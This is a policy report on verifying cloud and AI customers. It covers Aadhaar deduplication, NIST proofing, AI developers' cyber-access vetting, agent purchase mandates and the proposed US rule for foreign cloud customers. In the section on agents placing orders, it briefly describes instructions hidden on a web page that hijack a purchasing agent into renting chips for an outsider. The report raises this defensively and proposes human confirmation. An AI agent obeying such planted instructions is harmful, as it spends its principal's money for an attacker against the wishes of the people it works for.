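A trusted issuer might seem to make these searches unnecessary. Suppose that it gives each party exactly one credential with a unique number, and that every provider requires the credential. The businesswoman would have to use the same number for all four accounts. A and B could then add up the chips rented under that number, with no need to compare names or faces. They would still need a shared total, because a valid credential does not show how many chips its holder has already rented elsewhere. (Cryptographic methods can enforce some limits of this kind without revealing the holder's name, as a later section explains.)

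The issuer can promise that each holder has exactly one credential only if it knows that an applicant doesn't already have one. That is a negative claim, so the issuer has to search all its existing holders at each enrolment. Providers can then rely on the result without repeating the search.

India runs a search of this kind on a very large scale. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues residents a 12-digit identity number called Aadhaar, limited to one per person. UIDAI had generated 1.29 billion numbers by March 2021, according to *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), a report by CAG, the national auditor. Applicants normally give ten fingerprints, scans of both irises, a photograph, and details such as name, address and date of birth.

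UIDAI first compares the applicant's personal details with existing records, then compares the fingerprints and irises with those of everyone enrolled. It uses search systems from three vendors. If one system reports a duplicate, another checks the result, and staff review it before UIDAI rejects the application. Burt (2026) reported in *Open-source-based Bharat ABIS shows potential for national-scale deduplication* that UIDAI researchers have tested a new search system, based on open-source software, on 220 million identities.

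*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) puts the error rates of the kinds of biometrics approved for Aadhaar at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Even the lower rate would produce about 10,000 false matches in a search of a billion people, so Aadhaar has to combine several traits rather than rely on a single fingerprint. In UIDAI's trial with 40,000 people, using irises and ten fingerprints together was more than ten times as accurate as using either alone.

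UIDAI (2012) published error rates based on 84 million enrolments. The search missed 0.035% of duplicates, and 0.14% of people could not give usable biometrics. The full study, *UIDAI's Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, gives a false alarm rate of 0.057%, so at a million enrolments a day, staff would have to review about 570 false alarms. The system was making about 100 trillion comparisons a day at the time.

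UIDAI also estimated that 0.5% of enrolments were duplicate submissions, and predicted that only "a few thousand" duplicate numbers would get through once all 1.2 billion residents had enrolled. That matches its rates, since 0.035% of 6 million duplicate submissions is 2,100. But according to the CAG, UIDAI had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, over 200 times the 2,100 expected.

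UIDAI told the auditors that the search was 99.9% accurate, but could do somewhat worse for people with poor biometrics. With 6 million duplicate submissions, a miss rate of 0.1% would explain only about 6,000 duplicate numbers. The search would have had to miss about 8% of the submissions to produce 475,000. Otherwise, either far more people tried to enrol twice, or many duplicates arose in some way that the published miss rate did not cover. The auditors asked when UIDAI had issued the duplicate numbers and how long it took to find them, but did not receive this information.

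The cancelled numbers are less than 0.04% of all those issued, which may be acceptable for a welfare programme. Wayman argued in 2001 that even a check with a miss rate of a few percent would deter all but the most determined fraudsters, given the penalties. A limit on AI chips has to work against those determined fraudsters, and a foreign company may have little fear of the penalties.

More honest people also needed manual review than one would expect from the early false alarm rate. By March 2019, UIDAI had issued 8.9 million numbers after manual review, about 0.8% of those it issued to people with biometrics on file and 14 times the false alarm rate from 2012. Some of these people may have needed review for other reasons, but the false alarm rate should rise as the collection grows. An analysis published by the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, estimated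 that the chance that a match is mistaken would rise tenfold between the early and late stages of enrolment.

Mistakes in the records can have serious consequences for people. UIDAI issued cards with the same number to two teenagers, one in Ambala and one in Chhattisgarh, according to Jagran's Hindi-language report *यह कैसा खेल! एक नंबर दो आधार* (2026). The teenager in Ambala was dropped from the family's identity record and ration card.

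Aadhaar also has the kind of exemption Wayman warned about. UIDAI does not take fingerprints or iris scans from children under five, and had issued about 115 million numbers to them by March 2019. It links each child's number to a parent's and requires biometrics at five and again at fifteen. UIDAI told the auditors that the chance of duplicates was very low, but accepted that a search using personal details and a photograph may be less robust than a biometric search.

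A duplicate search also can't detect an invented person. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* describes how fraudsters could register false identities with artificially generated fingerprints. The search would find no match and treat each false identity as a new person. The issuer still needs identity proofing to confirm that a real person is present and that the fingerprints are theirs.

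A newly registered company is the corporate equivalent of an artificial fingerprint, because it is genuine and matches no existing customer. An issuer of credentials for renting chips would have to search for the people behind each company, who may live anywhere, whereas India's search covers only people who enrol in Aadhaar. Even if every country ran a perfect system, a person resident in two countries could get a credential in each unless the issuers searched each other's records.

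## How do cloud providers and other gatekeepers check a customer today?

A gatekeeper service is a business that controls access to something dangerous if misused, such as large-scale computing power, a restricted AI model or synthetic DNA. Gatekeepers differ widely in how much they ask of customers. Someone opening an ordinary cloud account needs little more than a phone and a payment card. A firm that wants an AI model to help write software exploits has to prove who it is, what work it does and how it protects its logins. Most of these checks are one-to-one, but several include a search that the customer may not notice.

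### Checking a person

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe in detail the identity-proofing steps outlined earlier. NIST wrote the guidelines for US federal agencies and the companies that check identities on their behalf, but a cloud provider could follow the same steps. Suppose a provider applies these steps to Larkfield's head of engineering.

The provider first works out which person the customer claims to be, a step NIST calls resolution. It collects the customer's name, date of birth, address (a phone number or email will do) and an official number, such as a passport number. A passport number usually identifies a single record.

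Next, the provider validates the evidence by confirming that the passport is genuine and accurate and comparing her details with a reliable source, ideally the authority that issued the document. These comparisons are one-to-one because the passport number identifies the record to check. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* allow document-inspection software to accept up to 10% of false documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones.

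The provider then has to check that the passport belongs to the woman presenting it. NIST calls only this step "verification", although this report also counts validation as verification. Software or a trained employee can compare her face with the photograph. She can also enter a code sent to her address or phone, log in to an existing account such as a bank account, or report the amount of a tiny payment made to that account. NIST does not allow providers to complete this step by quizzing her on personal facts.

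Finally, the provider opens the account and binds a login key to it, and from then on the customer only has to authenticate. The provider also sends a notice to an address it has validated, explaining what to do if the recipient never applied. The notice can expose a thief who has passed every check, but only if the address is the victim's.

The provider applies these steps more strictly when it wants a higher level of assurance. NIST designed the lowest of its three levels mainly to stop automated mass enrolment and the use of invented or stolen details. At the highest level, the applicant meets a trained employee in person and gives at least one biometric, such as a fingerprint.

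In the same process, the provider must check death records, since fraudsters use dead people's details. NIST also recommends searching records of earlier fraud for the applicant, her data or her device, and checking whether her device has already been used to enrol someone else. Searching for duplicate enrolments by face or fingerprint is optional.

NIST sets separate accuracy limits for the two kinds of biometric check. In a one-to-one comparison, the false match rate may be at most 1 in 10,000 and the false non-match rate at most 1 in 100. In a duplicate search, at most 1 search in 1,000 may raise a false alarm. If the comparisons are independent, software that just met the one-to-one limit would reach the search limit with ten people on file. With a million people on file, the provider would need a false match rate of about 1 in a billion, 100,000 times lower than the one-to-one limit.

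This is presumably why NIST wants the search tested on a collection at least 90% as large as the real one. NIST also forbids the provider from refusing anyone because of a search result until a person has reviewed it, and gives the example of twins who each open an account.

Under another rule, the error rates of a one-to-one check for any sex, age group or skin tone may be at most 25% worse than for the whole population, with the same threshold for everyone. The 2023 face algorithm described earlier would probably fail this test because of its wide gaps between groups.

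### Checking a company

NIST's guidelines cover only natural persons, so the provider needs another procedure for Larkfield itself. That procedure can follow the same order. The provider first uses a legal name, a country and a register number to establish which company Larkfield claims to be. It then checks these details against the register entry, as before, and confirms that the company still exists.

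OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a check on organisations whose own software uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI may ask for the legal name exactly as it appears in official records, an address, a tax or registration number, and business documents. It may also compare these details with company registers or tax records and carry out "compliance or risk screening".

Checking the owners takes more work, because the provider has to repeat the procedure for each company in the chain. For Larkfield, it would open the Irish register entry, then the entry for the Singapore holding company, then the one for the firm in Shenzhen. Where a register does not publish shareholders, the customer has to supply documents that show who they are, and the provider has to validate those too. Some cloud businesses already ask customers about their owners. Google Cloud, for example, may require buyers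 on its marketplace to list their executives and ultimate beneficial owners, and to supply identity or registration documents.

The provider also has to establish that the head of engineering is authorised to order on Larkfield's behalf. OpenAI may ask for information showing that the applicant has authority to complete the verification. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, described below, relies partly on the applicant's control of the customer's systems. An organisation applies from an account with its own email domain, if it has one, and only an owner or administrator of that account can submit the application. This is useful evidence because an outsider who had copied the company's register entry would not have that access. However, an administrator who can manage software accounts may not have the authority to commit the company to millions of dollars of chips.

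Watchlist screening works best at the end, when the provider has confirmed all the names. Larkfield could produce eleven: three companies in the chain, four directors, three owners and the head of engineering. If each search for an honest party has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, and the searches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^11, or about 10%. A thorough ownership check therefore sends more honest companies to manual review, even with the same screening software.

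| Step | The head of engineering | Larkfield | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish which party this is | Name, birth date, address, passport number | Legal name, country, register number | Collecting details |
| Test the evidence | Is the passport genuine and accurate? | Is the register entry current, and does it match? | Verification |
| Connect the applicant to it | Does her face match the photograph? | May she act for the company? | Verification |
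| Look behind it | Not needed | Who owns it, and where is its ultimate parent? | Verification, repeated up the chain |
| Look for other accounts | Search by face, device or personal details | Search by owners, directors and addresses | Identification (duplicate search) |
| Look for warning signs | Death, fraud and sanctions records | Sanctions and export lists, for every name found | Identification (watchlist screening) |
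| Bind a login key | A key for her account | A key for each authorised employee | Authentication at every later login |

### What cloud providers collect for billing

An ordinary cloud customer goes through few of these checks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks for an email address, contact details, a payment method and a billing address, then sends a code to the customer's phone. The account usually works within minutes. Customers can choose a personal or business account, but the standard steps for a business do not include looking it up in a companies register.

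AWS says it uses the phone number to verify identity and confirm who owns the account, but the verification code shows only that the applicant controls a phone. A successful card payment shows only that a bank will honour the card. Someone with a borrowed card and a prepaid phone could pass both checks under an invented name.

Cloud providers' customer checks mainly protect them against nonpayment. According to Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*, Google asks for a photo ID and a card or bank statement only rarely, when it sees suspicious activity in a billing account. The documents are meant to show that the customer is entitled to use the card, which a sanctioned company with its own bank account could easily prove.

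AWS must do more to check customers in India. Its *Manage accounts in India* explains that the country's computer emergency agency requires AWS to collect and validate a customer's identity before granting access. A company gives its tax number or certificate of incorporation, uploads a copy of the document, and names a director or another person in charge of operations. AWS checks that the document number is valid and that the name on the document matches the name on the account. AWS may have to repeat the check if the customer later changes the name or the document.

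The check that AWS describes compares a name, a number and a document. This would stop someone from inventing a company, but it does not by itself show that the person signing up works for the company. The duty to check also applies only if the customer gives a contact or billing address in India. A customer who gives an address elsewhere goes through the ordinary sign-up, so someone who wants to avoid the check has a reason to lie about the address, which is one of the details that the ordinary sign-up tests least.

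### Access to restricted AI models

AI developers ask much more of customers who want access to their most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI introduced its Verified Organization process in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), the process gave organisations access to advanced models if they supplied a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Despite its name, the process checked the identity of a person who vouched for the organisation. OpenAI now has separate checks for businesses and individuals, and may require either or both.

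OpenAI still limits each individual to verifying one account or organisation, and may block people who attempt more. Enforcing such a limit requires searching for duplicates. Looking up the exact ID number would be easy and would rarely mistake one person for another, but it would miss somebody who used a passport and then a driving licence. To catch that person, OpenAI would have to search by name and birth date, or by face.

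The strictest checks are for cybersecurity work. A model that can find flaws in software helps defenders to repair them and attackers to exploit them, so developers train models to refuse some requests and use filters to block others. Vetted customers get fewer refusals. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Blue is open to individuals and organisations, and covers defensive work such as analysing malware. Red covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, and only organisations can apply. Blue users still get the standard safeguards on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

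Individuals go through identity proofing and then have to secure their logins. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that the proofing includes a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI conducts it through Persona, the company whose watchlist figures appeared earlier. (A later section covers what such firms do with the data.)

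OpenAI requires at least one hardware security key for logins. This is a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. When the user registers the key, it sends signed information about which model of key it is, so OpenAI can tell a qualifying key from a passkey saved on a phone. Existing individual users had until 1 October 2026 to comply, a month later than Biometric Update had reported.

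A hardware key makes it much harder for a thief to take over an approved account, but it can't stop an approved user from lending the key. OpenAI users who lose their approval because they no longer have a qualifying key must verify their identity again, and the new application may fail. OpenAI has also removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and asked those users to reapply.

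Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and they provide a physical photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and Specialized Access is for those that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the highest tier.

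For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of professional work. A firm that tests other companies' security needs one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation, membership of the international forum for incident-response teams, or recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such a credential can instead show all of the following:

- business registration at least a year old
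- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with professional certifications
- a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers links to public registers and certification directories, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. In effect, it checks a customer's attributes against records that third parties hold. Requiring a year-old registration makes it harder to apply through a newly created company, but a fraudster can wait a year or buy an existing company.

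The programme also limits who can use an approval. Red Team Access covers up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose access. Both tiers require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

Google is more selective about its customers. In September, Flynn (2026) announced the Fairwind Program in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and the makers of widely used technology, and it had more than 650 partners at launch. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track what each employee does, and may not share or resell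 access.

The trade outlet SecurityWeek reported that Google would release Gemini 4 Argon first to a select group of trusted defenders through the Fairwind programme (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Other models are available much more widely. Kovacs reported in November that Google had opened Gemini 4 Carbon to paying developers and businesses (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*).

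### Checking what the customer wants it for

All three developers ask about the customer's purpose, which, unlike a name or a head office, cannot be checked against a register. A checker can verify only things that make the stated purpose plausible, such as Larkfield's past work, certified staff, or written permission from the owner of the system it wants to test. An honest testing firm and one bought by a criminal gang could present the same papers.

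The developers therefore add conditions that apply after approval. Anthropic keeps data on how programme members use its models to look for misuse, although it exempts some organisations. OpenAI requires members to work only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect identification and information about professional use to prevent all misuse, and says they work together with its other safeguards.

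Purpose also depends on who receives the results. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including a risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so such an organisation could pass every identity check and still not qualify.

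Makers of synthetic DNA have asked about purpose for much longer. Customers send these companies a genetic sequence and receive the physical DNA, which in a few cases could help someone build a dangerous virus. The US health department published screening guidance for them in 2010. The company collects the customer's name, address and institution, looks for warning signs, and checks the customer against government lists. It also compares the ordered sequence with known sequences from dangerous organisms.

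If the sequence matches, the company asks what the customer wants it for and whether the work fits the customer's institution. It can also contact the customer's supervisor or biosafety officer, who may confirm that the project exists. If the answers don't resolve the concern, under the guidance the company should not fill the order and should contact the FBI. The purpose check is therefore partly a one-to-one comparison of the customer's claim with what a third party knows, and the company applies it only when a search of the order finds a match.

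The health department revised its voluntary guidance in October 2023, extending it to other kinds of genetic material and to makers of benchtop machines that print DNA. A 2024 White House framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that follow its screening rules. In May 2025, an executive order called for officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days and to add terms for enforcing it. The British government published its own voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

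A cloud provider would find it harder to copy this approach, because an order for 4,000 chips looks the same whether the customer wants to design drugs or train a dangerous model. The provider can ask more questions about large orders, but size is a much cruder signal than a genetic sequence. In both industries, a customer can also split an order so that no single seller sees the whole. A dangerous sequence can be divided among several DNA makers, just as the businesswoman with four companies split her chip orders between two clouds.

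| Gatekeeper | What the customer claims | What the gatekeeper verifies | What it searches | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, standard sign-up | Contact and billing details | Control of a phone and a payment method | No search in the sign-up steps | Account and payment details |
| AWS in India | Name, company, a responsible manager | Document number and matching name | No search in the verification steps | The above, plus verification details |
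| OpenAI Daybreak, individuals | Identity and defensive purpose | Photo ID, a hardware key | Earlier verifications by the same person (implied by its limit) | Approval status, and usage data unless separately exempt |
| Anthropic's programme, organisations | Company identity, security work, security controls | Registration details and, for higher tiers, professional evidence | Earlier applications (implied by its limit of one per organisation) | Usage data, with some exemptions |
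| Google's Fairwind | Defensive or research purpose | Each user's login | The organisation's security and ethical record | Partners track their employees' access and use |
| DNA makers, US guidance | Name, institution and, for risky orders, purpose | Affiliation and legitimate use | Government lists and sequences of dangerous organisms | Orders, for at least eight years under the 2010 guidance |

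The AI developers' checks protect only the models they control. If a customer rents chips and runs a freely downloadable model on them, the model's developer has no account to refuse or suspend. Only the cloud provider can check the customer, and for an ordinary account it may know little more than a phone number and a payment card.

### When an AI agent places the order

Suppose Larkfield's head of engineering tells an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, to find and rent 4,000 chips. The agent has no passport and no entry in a companies register, so neither procedure above applies to it. The provider still has to check Larkfield and the employee who set up the account. It also has to establish that the order came from Larkfield's agent and that Larkfield allowed the agent to place it.

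Software usually logs in to a cloud service with an API key, a secret string that works like a password. The key identifies the account to bill, but anyone who copies it can use it, and the provider can't tell from the key whether a person, an authorised agent or a thief sent the order. Anthropic requires members of its programme who use such keys to replace them at least every seven days, and will stop allowing them for Defense Access on 15 December 2026.

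Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead. The customer's own identity system confirms a particular program's identity, and the program then receives a credential that expires after a short time. A stolen credential soon becomes useless, and the customer can give each agent its own identity. This method authenticates the software but does not establish what it may buy.

To show that, Larkfield can give the agent a signed mandate. The mandate would name Larkfield, identify the agent by its cryptographic key, and state what it may order, up to what amount and until what date. The provider would then make four checks:

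1. Larkfield's signature is genuine and comes from someone with authority to sign.
2. The agent controls the key named in the mandate.
3. The order falls within the limits.
4. Larkfield has not withdrawn the mandate.

All of these are one-to-one checks, including the last, because the mandate's number points to a single entry in a record of withdrawals.

An internet standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (2020), supports part of this. It distinguishes impersonation, in which a program looks identical to the user it acts for, from delegation, in which the credential names both. Delegation is much safer for chip orders. If the agent borrows the head of engineering's login, the provider's records show that she placed every order herself, and investigators can't separate her decisions from the agent's.

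Limits in a mandate are harder to enforce when there are several sellers. If Larkfield's agent shows a mandate for 4,000 chips to four providers, each can correctly accept an order for 4,000, and the agent ends up with 16,000. Larkfield could prevent this by issuing a separate mandate for each provider, with limits that add up to 4,000. But this only protects Larkfield from its own agent. Enforcing a legal limit on Larkfield would still require the providers to keep a shared total of its orders, whether an agent or a person placed them.

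An agent may also pass part of the task to other agents. Each agent's mandate should be no broader than that of the agent above it, and the provider has to check every signature back to Larkfield. If one agent in the chain works for an outside company, the provider may be serving a customer it has never checked. The access programmes deal with this by restricting resale. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak members to extend access to their own customers. Anthropic can approve a service in which the member's staff operate the model and review the results, and the client never gives the model instructions.

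Even a valid mandate doesn't prove that Larkfield wanted a particular order. Someone could hide instructions on a web page that the agent reads, to trick it into renting chips for them within its limits. All four checks would succeed, because the agent, its key and the mandate are genuine. For large orders, the provider could require the head of engineering to confirm the amount and the recipient with her own hardware key, through a channel the agent doesn't control.

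## Could every foreign cloud customer be checked?

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring every US cloud company that offers infrastructure as a service to verify the identity of every foreign customer, from a company renting thousands of chips to a student on a free trial. The rule has not come into force, but Commerce set out the duties in full and estimated their cost, and the affected companies replied in detail.

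### The two executive orders

The proposal began as a measure against hacking. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify foreign account holders. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which contains the proposed rule, attackers abroad rent US servers, use them to steal data or spy, and move to other servers before investigators can catch up. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not know who their own customers are.

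Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, US cloud providers would have to report to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. They would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers verified foreign customers.

Commerce combined the two orders in one proposal. It set no minimum size for the accounts that providers would have to check, because a hacker may need only one cheap server. That makes sense for hacking, but it covers far more customers than necessary if the main concern is the few who can train a large model.

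### What a provider would have had to do

Each provider would have written a "customer identification program", the banks' phrase, setting out how it collects customers' details and verifies them. The minimum details were:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account, with the date and time of each use

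According to Commerce's explanation of the rule, providers would collect this minimum from all prospective customers. The draft regulation requires it only for foreign customers and foreign owners. Providers could decide what to ask everyone else, as long as the answers were enough to tell whether they are American. Commerce left out national identity numbers, such as passport numbers, after commenters persuaded it that checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

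The provider would then verify each foreign customer, using documents or other evidence, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. US banks must meet the same standard. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to verify its foreign beneficial owners, which Commerce defined as individuals who own at least 25% of the company or exercise "substantial control" over it. The provider would keep records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used.

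Larkfield Robotics, as an Irish company, would have counted as a foreign customer. But it could have disclosed its parent in Shenzhen and still have got access to the chips, because the rule required providers to know their foreign customers and did not bar any country's companies by default. The provider might not even have learned about the parent. If no individual owned at least 25% of the parent, the provider would have had to look for whoever exercised "substantial control", a phrase that Commerce asked the public to help define.

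As a separate step, Commerce could have investigated and then imposed a "special measure", the 2021 order's term for prohibiting or restricting accounts for a particular foreign person, or for people in a country that was a significant source of abuse. A provider would need an attribute check to enforce a ban on a country and a watchlist search to enforce a ban on named people.

The rule implied other searches. Each provider would have had to tell Commerce how it would stop foreigners who failed verification from opening new accounts, which is difficult without searching for duplicates. Commerce also assumed in its cost analysis that providers would compare customers with government lists of known malicious cyber actors, although the draft section on customer identification, unlike the rule for banks, has no paragraph on government lists.

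Commerce would also have treated US resellers as providers, but let them adopt the program of the company whose services they sold. A US provider could have dealt with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own program. If the reseller lacked one and did not fix the problem, the provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

In its draft, Commerce asked each provider to describe its "redress" for honest customers who failed the check, including people whose details somebody else had used to open an account, but let the provider decide what to offer. The draft set no deadline for answering customers and, unlike NIST's rules on biometric searches, gave them no right to have a person review their case.

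### Sorting foreign customers from American ones

A US bank verifies every customer, so it doesn't have to decide whom to verify. The Commerce Department copied much of the banks' procedure but limited it to foreign customers, because the 2021 order dealt with foreign threats and rested on an emergency-powers law. A cloud provider would therefore have needed to know whether a customer was foreign before it knew whether to verify the customer's identity.

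One of the main objections from the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for web hosts, data centres and similar businesses, was that a provider would have to verify everybody to be confident that any one customer is not foreign. It argued that anyone on the internet could be a foreign customer.

The draft regulation supports the coalition's reading, although Commerce said in its explanation that providers would not have to verify the identity of Americans. Providers would have had to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be a US person. Before treating an account as exempt, the provider would also have had to verify, through the same procedures it used for foreigners, that the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons.

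"I am a US person" is a positive claim about an attribute, and a one-to-one check can test it if there is good evidence. The minimum details are poor evidence. The draft defines a US person as any US citizen, permanent resident, company organised under US law or person located in the United States. A name, an email address and a card number do not establish any of these, and an internet address shows only where a connection appears to come from. The national identity numbers that Commerce left out would have been more useful. Commerce evidently had doubts too, since it asked the public whether the minimum details would let providers tell foreign customers from others.

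A provider that wrongly treats an American as foreign puts the customer through an unnecessary check, but one that wrongly treats a foreigner as American lets the customer skip the check and may face civil or even criminal penalties. A cautious provider would therefore verify anyone it was unsure about, which could easily mean nearly everyone.

### What Commerce thought it would cost

Commerce's estimates in the Federal Register (2024) vary widely. The low estimate includes 25 core cloud providers. The high estimate adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers because Commerce didn't know how many of them resold cloud services, though it thought most probably did not.

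| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Providers affected | 25 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check, per provider per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Checking customers, per year | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the written programs, per year | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Everything else, per year | $95,352 | $27.4 million |
| Total per year | $270,672 | $171.7 million |
| Average per provider per year | about $10,800 | about $93,500 |

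The averages in the last row are each total divided by the number of providers. They slightly understate the cost to a provider that has every duty, because Commerce assumed that some providers already had a program or had no foreign resellers. For a provider with every duty, Commerce's figures for each task add up to about $17,600 a year in the low estimate and $96,800 in the high one.

Checking one new account would take an employee 20 minutes and cost $39. In both estimates, providers would spend more on revising their written programs each year than on checking customers.

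The low estimate is hard to believe. Commerce assumed that 20 of the 25 core providers would need a program and that each would check 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 in total. But the 25 should include the four large providers that Commerce itself says dominate the market. At Commerce's price per check, a provider with 100,000 new foreign accounts a year would spend $3.9 million on the checks alone.

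Commerce also counted only the accounts that would be subject to the rule. Suppose a provider has 100,000 new customers a year, 30,000 of them foreign. Checking only the foreign customers would cost about $1.2 million, but if the provider has to check everyone to find out who is foreign, it would pay $3.9 million.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought Commerce's high estimate of $39 per check was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported that each know-your-customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. At those prices, a provider running 1,000 checks a year would pay $500,000 to $4.5 million, compared with $39,000 at Commerce's rate.

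Opening a simple account clearly doesn't take a 210-day review, so the banks' figures are a poor guide to the average cloud customer. They may be a better guide to a customer like Larkfield, which could give the provider eleven names to check across three countries. A twenty-minute check would leave less than two minutes for each name. Both prices could be about right for different customers, and the total would then depend mostly on how many customers are companies with complicated ownership, a number Commerce did not estimate.

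Commerce did not quantify the benefits. It said it lacked the data to do so and could not say with certainty how many attacks target the industry.

### The objections

**The definition was too broad.** Commerce's definition covered services that supply basic computing resources and let customers run software that is "not predefined", but it did not define "predefined". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a blogging platform could qualify, so that anyone starting a blog would have to go through the identity program. Commerce also said that the definition covered proxy services, which relay a customer's internet traffic, and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. The coalition replied that customers can't run their own software on either.

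The coalition was probably right that these services don't fit the wording of the definition, but Commerce had a reason to want them included, since hackers use relays to hide where an attack comes from. But a proxy service is useless for training an AI model, so a rule about restricted computing power could leave out most of the disputed services.

**Small providers would struggle.** The coalition, whose members are mostly small or medium-sized businesses, complained that the rule had no safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would guarantee compliance. It expected well-funded providers to collect too much information to be safe, and small ones to face constant legal uncertainty. Commerce considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could then use the exempt providers. That reason is sound if the aim is to stop hacking, but much weaker for large-scale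 AI training, because a small web host lacks the hardware for it.

**Attackers would evade the check easily.** The Institute for Security and Technology, a security think tank, predicted in *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) that attackers would recruit Americans to open accounts for them, or invent American customers and sign up from a US internet address. It expected the rule to be a "mere inconvenience" to skilled government hackers and warned that the rule might create a false sense of security.

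In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, doubted that the rule would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that infiltrated critical US infrastructure. The group used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. An identity check at sign-up doesn't stop an attacker who takes over an honest customer's account.

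The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted a September 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives. The committee concluded that verifying foreign customers as the 2021 order proposed "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. The scheme it assessed collected national identity numbers. Commerce's version, published four months later, did not, which made it less burdensome but easier to fool.

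How easy evasion would be depends on how strictly providers check customers' claims to be American. If providers accept the claims at face value, an attacker can easily invent an American customer. If they demand good evidence, the attacker has to buy a stolen identity or pay a real person, who might talk to investigators. But then honest Americans have to supply the same evidence, and Commerce had promised that they wouldn't have to.

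**Foreign customers would lose trust in US providers.** The institute thought US companies would look bad abroad if they treated foreigners differently from Americans. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, made a similar point in a joint letter with other trade groups and also raised privacy concerns. According to the law firm Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, some commenters expected honest AI developers to move to providers outside the United States to avoid the checks.

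None of these groups estimated how much business US providers would lose, and most of them represent or work closely with companies that would have had to pay for the checks. Such losses are still plausible for ordinary web hosting, which a customer can buy in almost any country. They are less plausible for customers that need thousands of the most advanced chips, because those customers have far fewer sellers to choose from.

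### The case for going ahead

Commerce's argument did not depend on stopping every attacker at sign-up, because customer records could also help investigators after an attack. Investigators who trace an attack to a rented server may now find an account in a false name, or a foreign reseller with no useful records. A verified name, a payment trail and a log of internet addresses would give them leads, and could help them find and warn other victims. Even a false identity can be useful if the attacker uses the same card or address again.

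Egan and Heim, whose narrower scheme is described below, wrote in 2023 that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI computing power, even though the government was restricting exports of the chips themselves. They consider better knowledge of who uses that computing power essential to any effective control, whether the government wants a ban or only monitoring.

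Commerce received 21 comments when it asked for early public input in 2021, and it reported that commenters, too, generally favoured verifying all prospective customers. Doing so would have avoided the sorting problem but gone beyond what the 2021 order required. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also doubted that the emergency-powers law allows Commerce to regulate dealings between Americans.

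The critics showed that the check would be weak against skilled attackers, but not that it would be useless against careless ones, who may be far more numerous. Still, it was up to Commerce to show that the benefit was worth the cost, and it had no data on how many attackers of either kind use rented US servers.

### Watching what customers do

The proposal contained an alternative that most of its critics preferred. A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity program if it ran an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program", which looks for signs of abuse instead of checking every foreign customer's identity. It would work as follows:

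1. The provider lists warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents, unusual activity in an account, or complaints from victims and the police.
2. It monitors its accounts for them.
3. When it finds one, it responds, for example by contacting the customer, limiting how they can pay, closing the account or telling the police.
4. It updates the list as attackers change their methods.

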